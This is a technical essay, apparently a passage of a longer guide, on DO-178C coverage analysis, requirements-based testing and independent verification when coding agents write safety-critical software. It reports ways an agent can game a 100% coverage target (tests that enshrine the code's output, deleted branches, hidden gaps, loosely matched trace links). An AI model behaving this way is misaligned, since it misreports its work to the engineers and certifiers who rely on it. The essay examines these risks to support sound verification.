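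An example from Hayhurst and colleagues shows what this procedure can catch. The requirement is to compute A and (B xor C), where "B xor C" is true if exactly one of B and C is true. The programmer types B instead of A, so the code computes B and (B xor C). The four tests written from the requirement are FFT, TFF, TTF and TTT. All four pass, and a reviewer has accepted them as adequate. They would have given full MC/DC on correct code.

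On the faulty code, the coverage analysis shows that no test has exercised the xor with B false in a way that affects the result. An engineer who goes back to the requirement to write the missing test might choose A true, B false and C true. Under the requirement, the result should be true, but the program gives false, which exposes the wrong letter that the passing tests had missed.

Finding the coverage gap helped only because the engineer went back to the requirement. If a coding agent writes the missing test from the code instead, it will record "false" as the expected output because the code returns false when B is false, and the test will pass.

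### Why code goes unexercised

DO-178C lists several explanations for a gap, and each has its own remedy. The examples here come from the imaginary drone.

| Cause of the gap | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing test | A requirement covers radar failure, but no test simulates one | Write the test from the requirement |
| Missing or vague requirement | The code has a special rule for two aircraft at once, which no requirement mentions | Correct or add the requirement, then write tests from it |
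| Extraneous code, including dead code | A function from an earlier version remains, but nothing calls it | Remove it |
| Deactivated code | The program supports a second radar that this model doesn't carry | Show that nothing can switch it on by accident, and test it in any configuration that uses it |

The wrong letter in the xor example was a coding error, which none of these rows covers. The remedy is to correct the code and run the tests again.

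Dead code and deactivated code look the same in a coverage report because neither ran. Deactivated code is included by design, with documentation of when it runs, while dead code results from a mistake and cannot be run by any input. Definitions of dead code vary between organisations, and NASA's *Dead / Dormant Code and Safety Critical Software* also includes code that runs but whose result the program never uses.

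DO-178C introduced the wider term "extraneous code" because mistakes can also leave behind code that does run. The developer may keep extraneous code in the source files only after showing that it is absent from the executable program and that procedures will keep it out of future releases. Extraneous code that runs is harder to find. If an agent adds a line that logs every radar contact to a file, every test with a contact will execute that line, and the coverage report will show no gap. A reviewer can find the line only by trying to trace it to a requirement and failing.

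A missing requirement can also be hard to tell from extraneous code. Suppose an agent adds a check that ignores negative radar distances, and no test supplies one. The check might be a sensible precaution, or it might hide a sensor fault that the operator needs to know about. DO-178C's supporting material says that defensive programming doesn't replace a requirement for how the software should respond to abnormal inputs. Someone therefore has to decide what the drone should do with a negative distance. If the check stays, it usually needs a derived requirement, which goes to the safety assessors.

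Sometimes the test that would close a gap is impossible or dangerous to run. In a second paper, *EQ-Robin* (2025), Lee and Nam give an example of a decision with five conditions and a minimal suite of six tests. If the real system can't produce one of those six combinations, one condition loses its only pair and coverage is incomplete, although the code hasn't changed. Their tool looks for another set of six that avoids that combination, and if there isn't one, it suggests extra tests.

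### What the compiler adds

At Level A, the developer must also check instructions that the compiler added and that don't trace to the source code. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate from Boris Beizer, who wrote a standard text on testing, that a test suite covering every source statement might cover 75% or less of the statements in the object code. DO-178C makes checking this additional code a separate objective and extends the check to code added by the linker and any other tools that help produce the final program.

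A team may measure coverage on the object code instead of the source code. Rapita Systems notes that the team still needs to look at the source, because a compiler can merge or rearrange source code when it optimises. At Level A, some analysis of both is always necessary.

Tests can also take every branch in the object code without satisfying MC/DC, so branch coverage of the object code can't replace it. For (A or B) and C, a C compiler typically produces instructions that evaluate A first, evaluate B only if A is false, and evaluate C only if A or B was true. Each evaluation has two outcomes, so there are six branches. The tests TFT, FTF and FFT take all six. These same three tests satisfied MC/DC when the programmer split the decision in two, and they still don't show that the transponder receiver can cause a warning. Chilenski and Kurtz found that branch coverage of object code is not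 equivalent to MC/DC in general, and that the main difference is that MC/DC requires proof of each condition's independent effect.

### Links between components

The parts of a program can each have full coverage and still not work together. DO-178C therefore has a separate objective for data and control coupling from Level C upwards. Data coupling means one component depends on data from another. Control coupling means one component affects whether or when another runs. According to LDRA's *Understanding and Measuring Data Coupling & Control Coupling*, the standard requires an analysis to confirm that requirements-based tests exercised both.

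LDRA gives an example of data coupling in which one routine calculates a value and another displays it. A tester could cover every line of the display routine by supplying the value by hand, but in the real program that routine might run before the calculation and show an old value. The database from SpecBench had a similar fault. Its code for joining tables and its code for grouping rows each worked alone but failed in combination.

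The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) states that the two analyses differ in type and purpose and that both are necessary. They depend on a design that specifies the interfaces and dependencies between components. If a coding agent goes straight from a task description to working code, nobody has a list of the intended interfaces and dependencies to compare with the tests.

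### Does more coverage find more faults?

The best-known evidence against coverage as a target is *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014), which measured how many deliberately planted faults each of 31,000 test suites detected in five large Java programs. Among suites with the same number of tests, coverage had only a low to moderate correlation with fault detection, and stricter coverage measures predicted it no better than simpler ones. Suites with higher coverage do tend to find more faults, but much of this is because they also tend to have more tests.

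*The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation* (Gay, Staats and colleagues, 2015) studied tests that a tool had generated to reach coverage, using four coverage criteria and seven example systems. Random suites of the same size often found as many faults, and sometimes more. Random suites cut down to just enough tests for full coverage found up to 13.5% more faults than the suites generated for coverage.

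A test generator that aims for coverage can stop as soon as a condition has affected the outcome of a decision, even if no output that the test checks would change. Lee and Nam's *EQ-Robin* mentions a stricter measure, observable MC/DC, that addresses this problem. Gay and colleagues found that it helped in part.

Neither study is an argument against the DO-178C procedure, because neither measured how many faults engineers find when they investigate gaps in requirements-based tests. Inozemtseva and Holmes used the ordinary test suites of open-source projects, and Gay and colleagues compared generated tests with random ones. The results of Gay and colleagues even support the standard's position, because coverage was more useful for checking tests created for another purpose than as a target for creating tests.

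### Test suites written by language models

Language models can now generate tests for coverage far more cheaply than engineers can. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined what such tests leave out. They had four models write tests for 895 complicated Java functions under four prompting strategies, which produced 14,320 test files. The models worked from each function's source code, without separate requirements, so in DO-178C's terms this was structural testing.

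About 72% of the files compiled, ran successfully and contained real tests. Of the other 3,991, 623 contained wrong expectations, meaning that a test's expected result didn't match what the existing function produced. Shi and colleagues note that a coverage tool can still count the code that such a test ran before failing. These failures are at least visible, but when the function is wrong and the model copies the function's output as the expected result, the test passes.

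Shi and colleagues then checked which special inputs the usable tests had tried. For true-or-false parameters, the tests tried each value in over 93% of cases. They tried a negative number in 23.8% of the cases where one was possible, a null (a reference to nothing) in 34.8%, and an empty string or collection in 38.8%. These figures may be somewhat low, because the analysis couldn't determine the value of 29.3% of the inputs. But the ranking is plausible, and the models did well when the code itself suggested the value to try.

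In one of their examples, a function begins by checking whether a string is null or empty. Testing it with an empty string and a normal one makes the decision come out both true and false, so decision coverage is complete without a null. MC/DC would also require a null, because the tests must show that the first condition affects the outcome. But if the programmer forgot to check for null, no structural measure would call for that test, because the code contains no such condition.

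Shi and colleagues removed the contents of each catch block, the code that runs after an error, and reran the tests to see whether they checked error handling. The tests detected only 10% of these removals. They detected 31% of removals from the default branch of a switch statement, which handles any value the programmer didn't list. The tests detected 84% of changes to returned values, but only 33% when the researchers returned an object of the right type with default contents.

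Better prompting helped with some of this. GPT-5.4 covered 33% of the null cases when given a plain request and 69% after it received a list of planted faults that its first tests had missed. With the same feedback, it still detected only 13% of the emptied catch blocks. Newer models would probably do better, but error handling is difficult to test because the test must first cause a failure, such as a sensor that stops responding. Much of the code in safety-critical software exists to handle such failures.

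Models also make mistakes when generating MC/DC tests. At a conference on medical devices, Dorin (2026), in *Leveraging AI for MC/DC Unit Test Case Generation in Safety-Critical Systems*, reported deficiencies in tests that language models generated for common logical expressions, and further risks with more complex decisions. Unusually written code caused particular trouble. Dorin also warns that people tend to take a model's confident tone as a sign that the coverage is adequate, but concludes that MC/DC test generation can be reliable when the model is combined with traditional analysis tools and human supervision.

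That seems right for coverage, because an ordinary tool can measure whether a suite achieves MC/DC, however confident the model's answer sounded. Choosing the inputs doesn't require a language model either. The algorithm in Lee and Nam's first paper builds the minimum n + 1 tests directly from any decision whose n conditions each appear once. It reached full unique-cause MC/DC on all 25 decisions tested, 15 of them derived from the specification of TCAS II, an aircraft collision avoidance system. But neither an algorithm nor a model can determine from the code alone what the result should have been.

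### An AI-made suite with 100% coverage

Suppose a coding agent delivers a program and a test suite that passes with 100% MC/DC. If the measurement is sound, every condition can affect its decision, and every statement ran at least once. The program therefore has no unreachable code, which few human teams achieve without a lot of work. The figure doesn't show that the thresholds are right or that the program implements every requirement. Whether it shows that any output is correct depends on where the expected outputs came from.

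An agent that has to keep working until the coverage tool reports 100% has several easy ways to finish. It can write a test from the code and accept whatever the program returns as correct, split a decision so that it needs fewer tests, or delete a branch that no test reached. Any of these might occasionally be the right response. But each gap was a sign that a test, a requirement or the code was wrong, and the final report won't show the gaps that the agent closed.

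For this reason, the first coverage report is more informative than the last. Hayhurst and colleagues advise certification authorities to ask whether the test inputs came from the requirements rather than the source code, and to expect an explanation of exactly which code the tests missed and why. A team that uses agents could meet that request by saving the coverage results from the first run of the requirements-based tests, before the agent changes anything, and having an engineer determine the cause of each gap.

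## Why must tests come from requirements rather than from the code?

Every test has an input and an expected result. The code can suggest useful inputs, but it shows only what the program does, which is what the test is supposed to check. In a certified project, the expected result comes from a written requirement.

### From one requirement to a set of tests

Suppose the imaginary drone's software is required to warn the operator whenever another aircraft is 500 metres away or closer. A tester starts with normal-range cases for conditions the drone will meet in ordinary operation, then adds robustness cases for conditions that shouldn't arise but might. DO-178C calls for both. Under NASA's software engineering handbook, safety-critical software should likewise work during hardware faults and other abnormal conditions.

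| Kind of case | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, typical value | Aircraft at 200 m | Warning |
| Normal, at the limit | Aircraft at 500 m, then at 501 m | Warning, then no warning |
| Normal, over time | Aircraft approaches to 400 m and leaves again | Warning starts at 500 m and stops beyond it |
| Robustness, overflow | Aircraft 50,000 m to the east | No warning |
| Robustness, invalid input | Radar reports a distance of −40 m | Not covered |
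| Robustness, timing | Radar reports more aircraft than the software can process in one cycle | Not covered: the requirement sets no time limit |
| Robustness, abnormal start-up | Power fails and returns in flight, before the radar is ready | Not covered |

In the overflow case, a program that calculates distance by squaring coordinates would get 2.5 billion, but a signed 32-bit integer can only hold up to about 2.1 billion. On many processors the result wraps round to a negative number, which is less than 500 squared, so the drone would warn about an aircraft 50 kilometres away.

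In three of the seven rows, the requirement gives no expected result. Such gaps are common, and finding them is one of the main benefits of robustness testing. Under DO-178C, robustness tests are also requirements-based tests, so a tester who can't find the expected result in the requirements has to report the gap. The tester can complete the row only after someone with authority over the requirements fills the gap.

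Each finished test gets a trace link to its requirement. A reviewer checks that the test's expected result follows from that requirement. After the test runs, the team has to explain every difference between the expected and actual results. Changing the expected result to match the program's output is the quickest way to remove a difference, but it is legitimate only if the requirement shows that the expected result was wrong.

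The forum that clarifies DO-178C says that test cases should be developed from requirements at all levels, A to D. It gave this answer in a paper that EUROCAE published, after some companies asked whether the standard permitted tests written from the code. They asked because its glossary says that a test case may serve "to exercise a particular program path".

### A fault recorded as the right answer

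The first line below is a faulty implementation of the drone's requirement, and the second is a test that someone wrote by reading that code.

```c
bool warn(int metres) { return metres < 500; }
assert(warn(500) == false);
```

The programmer should have typed `<=`. The test uses the right input, the value at the limit, but its expected result came from the faulty comparison. So the test passes, and it will fail if anyone corrects the code. A tester working from the requirement would have expected `true`, and the test would have exposed the fault.

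The test oracle problem is the difficulty of knowing what output is correct. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 178 publications and found that many systems feed compiler errors and test failures back to the model until its tests run, but it still lists correct oracles among the open problems.

Reviewers need to check whether an oracle is too strict as well as whether it is too lax. *LLM-Based Test Generation*, another survey (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a function that must return a sorted copy of a list without changing the original. A test that checks only the sorted copy would miss a program that also changes the original. A test that requires a particular order for equal items would reject a correct program, because the requirement doesn't specify one.

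### How faulty code misleads a model

*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) compares tests that language models wrote from faulty code with tests they wrote from the corrected code. The code came from Defects4J, a collection of real faults from open-source Java projects that includes each program before and after its correction. Eleven models wrote tests from both versions of 318 methods, and the researchers ran every test on both versions. They called a test misguided if it passed on the faulty code and failed on the corrected code, and effective if it did the reverse.

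| Average per model setting | Tests written from faulty code | Tests written from corrected code |
|---|---|---|
| Misguided tests | 138 (3.84%) | 16 (0.46%) |
| Effective tests | 104 (2.98%) | 304 (8.51%) |

The percentages are small because most tests never trigger the fault. Among the tests that did, models shown the faulty code wrote more that required the faulty behavior than that exposed it. For example, one method was supposed to compare the contents of two pieces of text, but its faulty version returned "not equal" when Java stored them as different types. A model read that code and wrote a test requiring "not equal".

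Better models may not solve this. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen found that the models that wrote the most effective tests from correct code also wrote the most misguided tests from faulty code, with a correlation of 0.90. A model that reads code more accurately also reproduces its faults more faithfully. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at noticing that something is wrong, but the code alone doesn't show that the drone's limit should include 500.

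Giving a model the task description doesn't help much if it can also see the code. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs that five models had written for three sets of Python exercises, and had the same models write tests for them. The fault detection rate was about 13 percentage points lower when the models saw both the description and the code than when they saw only the description. When the models could see the code, removing the description changed the rate by only about 2 points. Asking the models to reason step by step or to check their own tests didn't close the gap.

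Konstantinou and colleagues also followed the usual order of work with a coding agent, asking for a program and then, in the same conversation, for tests. Those tests detected about 14% of the faults, while tests that the models wrote in a fresh conversation, from the description alone, detected 25%. The researchers had left out the easy faults, so neither figure is a general detection rate. Line coverage was nearly the same for both sets of tests, mostly above 95%, so a coverage report would not have shown which set was better.

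Models are fairly good at finding inputs that reveal faults, so the weakness of their tests is mainly in the expected results. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*. They had models write both programs and tests, discarded the faults that almost any test would reveal, and kept only the hardest fault for each task, which left 6,066. Test suites selected for coverage made between 32% and 39% of these faults produce a wrong output but detected only 1% to 2% of them, because the tests usually didn't expect the right output. When the models wrote the expected results from the task description with the code hidden, detection improved by only about 6.6% on average. Hiding the code is therefore necessary, but it doesn't make a model's expected results reliable.

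### Faults that the tests protect

Most of the harm from a wrong test comes later. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted small faults in 145 past changes to three large Python projects and kept only the faults that the projects' own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then wrote tests for the changed code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of these tests enforced the planted fault, and only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it.

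Test generators would not normally keep even those few revealing tests. They usually accept a test only if it passes on the current code, and they repair or discard the rest. A test that reveals a fault fails on the current code, so this process removes the tests that a safety engineer would most want to see. Charoosaei and colleagues had to keep the failing tests specially to count them.

The researchers then followed the tests that enforced a fault through up to 49 later changes to each project. Between 83% and 91% still enforced it at the end, and nearly all the others stopped only because a programmer had rewritten the faulty code. In two of the projects, the developers' own tests caught fewer than 8% of these faults over the same period. An engineer who later corrects such a fault will see a test fail and may conclude that the correction is wrong.

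Tests written from code are useful when a team has already accepted a program and wants to reorganise it without changing its behaviour, because its current behaviour is then the right standard to test against. Models write such tests well. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026) had ten model configurations write tests for 100 correct Python classes. Where the suites ran, they detected 90% to 96% of small planted changes, against 88% for human-written suites, although the two groups ran on different subsets of the classes. But detecting changes doesn't establish that the original behaviour was right, which a certification test has to do.

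### What a specification adds

If faulty code makes tests worse, a good specification should improve them, and the effect is large. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) compared two versions of a tester that differed only in their instructions, with the same number of tests and the same repair procedure. Neither version took its expected results from the code. One worked from a short task description (a ticket) and an instruction to try invalid inputs and edge cases. The other also had a list of rules for the program's behaviour.

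Programs repaired with the second tester's help were correct 38 percentage points more often. A further experiment showed that the information in the rules mattered far more than their layout. The tester found 27 of 30 faults when the rules were written as an ordinary paragraph, but only 2 when it had to plan its tests methodically without the rules. Tests written from the ordinary ticket also rejected 33% of correct programs, because the tester had to guess what should happen in unusual cases, while tests written from the rules rejected none.

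Most of the tasks were small Python functions whose tickets the researchers deliberately left incomplete, which favours the specification. But the advantage was even larger on six tasks whose rules came from published standards. It disappeared on tasks with a complete ticket and a difficult algorithm. So writing better requirements helps most where the usual ticket leaves behaviour unspecified. In embedded software, that is often the handling of bad inputs and failures.

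There is less evidence from embedded C. *EmbC-Test* (Harnot, Komarnicki and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in use at Hydac Software, a German company. The tool takes one software requirement, searches the project's files for related code and older tests, and gives all of this to a language model, which writes a test in Python. In the configurations that used this search, 84.5% of the tests passed validation at runtime, compared with 50.5% when the model got no project files. Two experts reviewed the output of the best configuration. They accepted 38.9% of the tests as written, wanted changes to 55.6% and rejected 5.6%.

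The tests reached at most 67% line coverage and 43% branch coverage in a single run, while the company's manual suites, which engineers had refined over months, reached 93% and 76%. The more serious concern is that the tool gives the model the C source code along with the requirement, as in the experiments where the code had more influence than the description. The model needs some of that code to call functions correctly. Liang and colleagues distinguish between using the source to show how to build a test and using it to supply the expected answer. A safer tool would give the model the function names and data types from the header files and withhold the function bodies. Harnot and colleagues didn't test that arrangement or measure how many real faults their tests found.

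### When the model fills a gap

A program has to do something in every situation, including those that no requirement covers. One of Haeri and Ghelichi's tickets called for a function that turns a range such as "2-5" into the list 2, 3, 4, 5, but it didn't cover reversed ranges. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote code that reports an error for "5-1". Returning an empty list or counting down from 5 to 1 would also have satisfied the ticket. Reporting an error was sensible, but it was a design decision that nobody had requested.

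On the drone, such a choice can affect safety. Suppose the radar sends no data for two seconds. An agent might write code that keeps using the last known distance, treats the sky as clear, or warns the operator. If the code treats the sky as clear, it gives no warning while the radar can't detect aircraft. If it warns at every dropout, the operator may learn to ignore the warnings. The right choice depends on how often the radar drops out, whether another sensor is working, and what the operator does after a warning. The people who assess the safety of the whole drone have that information, and the agent probably doesn't.

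Under DO-178C, the developer records such a choice as a derived requirement, along with the reason for it. The safety assessors may accept it, change it or find that it creates a new hazard. Only then can a tester write a test with a justified expected result. Choices that don't affect what the software does, such as variable names, don't need this treatment.

Human programmers also fill gaps and forget to report them. But a programmer who doesn't know how to handle missing radar data will often stop and ask, because a wrong guess means redoing the work. A coding agent usually keeps going, since its task is to deliver working code. Engineers can instruct it to stop at gaps or list its assumptions. In the range example, Claude Opus 4.8 flagged that its code didn't handle negative numbers. A list of such limitations gives a reviewer a good start, but it may be incomplete. Haeri and Ghelichi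 found missing input checks in the work of every model they tried.

### Requirements written after the code

A team with a finished program and no requirements might ask a model to write the requirements from the code. This kind of reverse engineering is older than language models, and DO-178C allows it for recreating missing documents when a company upgrades older software, provided that the result meets the same objectives. Agents make it very easy, so it will tempt any team that built a prototype quickly and now wants to certify it.

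Models can write more effective tests when they first infer what the code was meant to do. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen told models to look for errors in each faulty method and describe what the programmer had probably intended. They then hid the code and had the models write tests from the description. The average number of effective tests per model rose from 104 to 230, and misguided tests fell from 138 to 87. When the models used a simpler description, letting them see the code as well removed most of that description's benefit.

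The researchers also read all 318 descriptions from two of the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the correct behaviour in 62% of cases and kept the fault in 15%. The figures for Qwen3-Coder-Plus were 47% and 21%. The remaining descriptions did neither; some were too general to show either.

These results probably overstate how well the method works. Defects4J is public, so models may have seen the corrected programs in training. The intended behaviour was also often easy to guess. In one example, the code inserted text into a web page without converting special characters, which any experienced web programmer would recognise as a mistake. The fault in the drone's 500-metre limit is harder to spot, because `metres < 500` is reasonable code. A model would most likely describe it as a warning for aircraft closer than 500 metres. That description would turn the fault into a requirement, and tests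 written from it would pass with complete coverage and every trace link in place.

As Liang and colleagues note, a description that comes from faulty code is still derived from the implementation, even if the tester sees only the description. In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, a certification specialist says that low-level requirements are meant to describe intended behaviour. To find out whether `metres < 500` was intended, someone has to compare it with a source independent of the code, such as the system requirements, the safety analysis or the people who will fly the drone. Requirements recovered from code help with that comparison because they show those people what the software does in terms they can check. Until they have checked it, the recovered requirements only describe what the code already does.

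### How much of the writing can agents do?

Some engineers would reply that agents can do much of the paperwork as well as the code. If a requirement takes minutes to draft instead of hours, a team has time to write all its requirements first and cover far more abnormal conditions than it does now. *Enabling Digital Transformation in Aerospace* (Lalchandani, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses Boeing's in-house AI to draft high-level and low-level requirements for airborne software and derive normal and edge-case tests from them. The system checks the tests by planting single faults in sample design models and seeing whether the tests detect them. That is a reasonable check on the tests, but it can't find a mistake in a drafted requirement if the design model contains the same mistake.

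*From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma and Eistv, 2026) tested how accurately five models turn requirements into oracles, which are code that judges whether an output is correct. The researchers wrote plain-language requirements for ten faults from a Java library and gave them to the models without the source code. The oracles' verdicts agreed with the researchers' reading of the requirement in 66% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. The models did well on simple rules and badly on a rule that involved counting digits to choose a number type. Ten faults are too few for firm conclusions, and some of the models were small and old. Still, even the best model gave the wrong verdict about one time in nine, so each expected result needs a review.

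Reviewing tests takes time, but less than writing them from scratch. The Hydac tool generates about 270 tests an hour, while the company's engineers write about one. For a library with 57 requirements, Harnot and colleagues estimate that the work would fall by two-thirds, from 57 hours to 19.2. Generating 57 tests takes only about 13 minutes, so engineers would spend nearly all of the 19.2 hours reviewing and correcting them, at around 20 minutes a test. The saving would shrink if they had to review more carefully, as they would for flight controls, and the benefit would be lost if they approved the tests without reading them.

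A tool can confirm that every requirement has a trace link to some code and some test, but someone has to read them to tell whether the link is correct. An agent that has to link every function to a requirement can usually find one that sounds related. This hides code that nobody asked for, which would otherwise show up as unlinked functions. A team can keep that information by having the agent record which requirement it is working on as it writes each function, and by allowing it to answer "none".

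Agents seem most useful for proposing robustness cases. A model can quickly list dozens of ways a radar might fail, and a reviewer can reject a poor suggestion in a few seconds. Engineers and safety assessors will decide the right response to each failure, so the model's guesses about expected results are questions for them to answer. Whether a second model could take over some of the review depends on how often it would misread a requirement in the same way as the first.

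### Correct code, wrong requirement

Requirements-based testing can't make up for an unsafe requirement, as the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed. The crashes killed 189 people in Indonesia and 157 in Ethiopia. The aircraft had a flight-control function called MCAS, which moved the tail's horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In their 2019 final report on the first crash, Indonesia's accident investigators found that MCAS was vulnerable to a false reading because it relied on a single sensor, and that its designers had made incorrect assumptions about how pilots would respond. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported the same year that Boeing had tested those assumptions in a simulator without simulating the false sensor reading that could trigger MCAS or the cockpit alerts that the same failure would set off.

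## Can the AI that wrote the code also verify it?

Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS did not include the failure that its design handled badly. A check can't expose a mistaken assumption if it relies on the same assumption. Safety standards try to reduce this risk by requiring independent checks, but they define independence in terms of people and organisations, and a coding agent is not a person or an organisation.

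### Three definitions of independence

DO-178C has the least demanding definition of independence. Someone other than an item's developer must verify it, or a tool may do so if its check is equivalent to a person's. According to LDRA's account of the standard's supporting material, independence is meant to stop a single misinterpretation from affecting both the design and its verification. Where independence applies, the programmer who wrote the source code can't also write the tests of its low-level requirements, but may write the tests of the high-level requirements because more people usually contribute to those.

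A similar rule covers tools. Tool qualification provides evidence that a team can trust a tool without fully checking its output. For the two strictest qualification levels, the topic paper *FTP1041* (Forum for Aeronautical Software, 2024) advises that a tool's developers should not write the cases for checking that tool in use.

ISO 26262 grades how independent people must be to carry out its confirmation measures, which are reviews of the main safety documents, an audit of the process and an assessment of the product's overall safety. The lowest mandatory grade requires someone other than the author. The next requires someone outside the team who reports to a different direct superior. The highest requires someone outside the department, with separate management, resources and authority over the product's release. At ASIL D, the strictest level for cars, the safety assessment requires the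 highest grade.

IEEE 1012, a general standard for verification and validation, splits independence into three kinds. IEEE (2005) defined them as follows in the standard's 2004 edition:

- **Technical:** the verifiers took no part in the development, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools. If separate tools would cost too much, the verifiers test the shared ones to make sure that they don't hide errors.
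- **Managerial:** a separate organisation decides what to examine, how and when, and reports its findings without needing the developers' approval.
- **Financial:** the developers don't control the verification budget, so they can't stop the work by diverting its money.

NASA requires all three for its largest projects, including human spaceflight. *SWE-141*, part of NASA's software engineering handbook, adds that the verifying organisation can't belong to a company associated with the developer.

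The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, from a 1993 report on the Space Shuttle's software, cites the US Air Force's experience that findings took longer to reach the developers when the verifiers were further from the daily work. But a verification team inside the same company tends to overlook the same things as the developers because it shares their environment and culture, and a team that works alongside them may approve their bad decisions without noticing.

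### Four ways to check an agent's code

The table shows how these definitions would most naturally apply to a coding agent's work. A fresh context is a new session in which the model receives nothing from the earlier conversation.

| Who checks the agent's code | DO-178C | ISO 26262 confirmation measures | IEEE 1012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same agent, in the same session | Not independent | Not independent | None of the three kinds |
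| The same model in a fresh context | Possible only as a tool, with evidence that its check is equivalent | No credit without a responsible person | Weak technical independence: a new reading of the requirement, but a shared tool |
| A model from another provider | As above, though it is easier to argue that the tool is different | No credit without a responsible person | Stronger technical independence |
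| A human reviewer | Independent, if the reviewer didn't develop the item | Independent, if far enough from the author for the grade | Technical independence; the rest depends on who manages and pays the reviewer |

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) proposes a version of the IEEE definitions of independence for AI agents. For technical independence, the verifying agent must not see the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests, and it may use a different model. For managerial independence, the program that runs the builder must not start, configure or stop the verifier. The paper replaces financial independence with independence of incentives: the verifier's objective must not depend on the builder's success. A verifier instructed to get the build to pass would break this rule.

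Financial independence still matters in its literal sense, because every step an agent takes costs money. A project manager who is short of time can cut the verifier's budget until it checks very little.

### Who is the developer when a person only wrote the prompt?

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to write the drone's warning function and then reviews the result. A company might argue that the engineer is an independent verifier because the agent developed the code. This argument would be convenient for the company, which would need one engineer instead of two.

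Having the engineer who wrote the prompt also review the code conflicts with the purpose of the rule, though. Suppose the software must give a warning when another aircraft is 500 metres away or closer. If the engineer misremembers this and prompts for a warning when an aircraft is "closer than 500 metres", the agent will write `metres < 500`, which gives no warning at exactly 500 metres. The engineer will review the code, find that it matches the prompt and approve it. The same mistake then affects both the code and its verification.

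Using a second session to write the tests doesn't help catch an engineer's mistake if the same engineer writes both prompts from memory. Both sessions would start from that mistake, even if they used models from different companies.

The case is less clear if the engineer pastes in the approved requirement word for word. The engineer then adds much less interpretation, but still chooses which files the agent sees, answers its questions and decides when the result is good enough, which are all developer's decisions. An engineer who runs a conventional code generator does much the same, and nobody would normally call that engineer independent of the generated code. DO-178C doesn't settle this for language models, but the safer reading is that whoever directs the agent and accepts its output is the developer. A second person should then verify the code, starting from the original requirement.

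### Programs that fail together

Even people who work separately can make the same mistake. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand and the failures are unrelated, both will fail on about one input in a million. But if the failures have a common cause, both could fail on one input in a thousand. Engineers call this common-mode failure.

In the classic experiment on this, from 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. This works very well if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write the same program in Pascal, without communicating. The program had to decide from a set of radar points whether to launch an interceptor missile, using 15 mostly geometric conditions.

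Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. Each answer had 241 true-or-false values, and a single wrong value counted as a failure.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, about ten times the number expected if the programs failed independently. That expected number is about 126. To calculate it, use each program's own failure rate to find the chance that none of them fails on an input and the chance that exactly one does, subtract both from 1, and multiply by a million.

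Later work by the same team, recounted in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of fault, chiefly in the geometry. The students made similar mistakes because they found the same parts of the problem difficult, not because they copied each other.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding agents, using the original specification, the same 200-test screen and a million new random inputs. They tried 69 combinations of five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the screen. Of these, 27 never failed. Among the other 21, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

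Most of the shared failures came from one mistake. Two of the conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the points form a triangle with an angle wider than 90 degrees. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent tools. There were 158 pairs of programs from different tools in which both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs, both failed on exactly the same inputs.

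The same mistake would also defeat a verifier. If it calculates the expected result with the wrong circle, the faulty program passes its test.

Majority voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with coding agents. However, one program caused more than half of the single programs' failures, and any two sound programs can outvote it. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, apparently because at least two of their three members had the circle mistake, which was common enough to survive the vote.

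*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found similar overlap in failures across a much larger set of problems. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. On ordinary inputs, about 66% of pairs of faulty programs shared significantly more failures than chance would predict. On edge cases, such as maximum-size inputs, 72% did.

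They also estimated how much this overlap reduces the benefit of voting. When five programs voted, the average chance of getting every test right rose from 0.88 to 0.91. That was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given, and when all five programs came from the same model, the share was only 24%. Using different models helps, but no combination did better than the best single model. Changing the prompt style made almost no difference, which is a concern for any team whose "independent reviewer" is the same model with new instructions.

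Some of the overlap comes from hard inputs, which make many programs fail no matter who wrote them. Nogueira and colleagues' calculation assumes that all the tests in a group are equally hard, so it probably overstates how alike the models are. This matters little for safety, because a hard input that both the builder and the verifier get wrong is dangerous whatever the reason.

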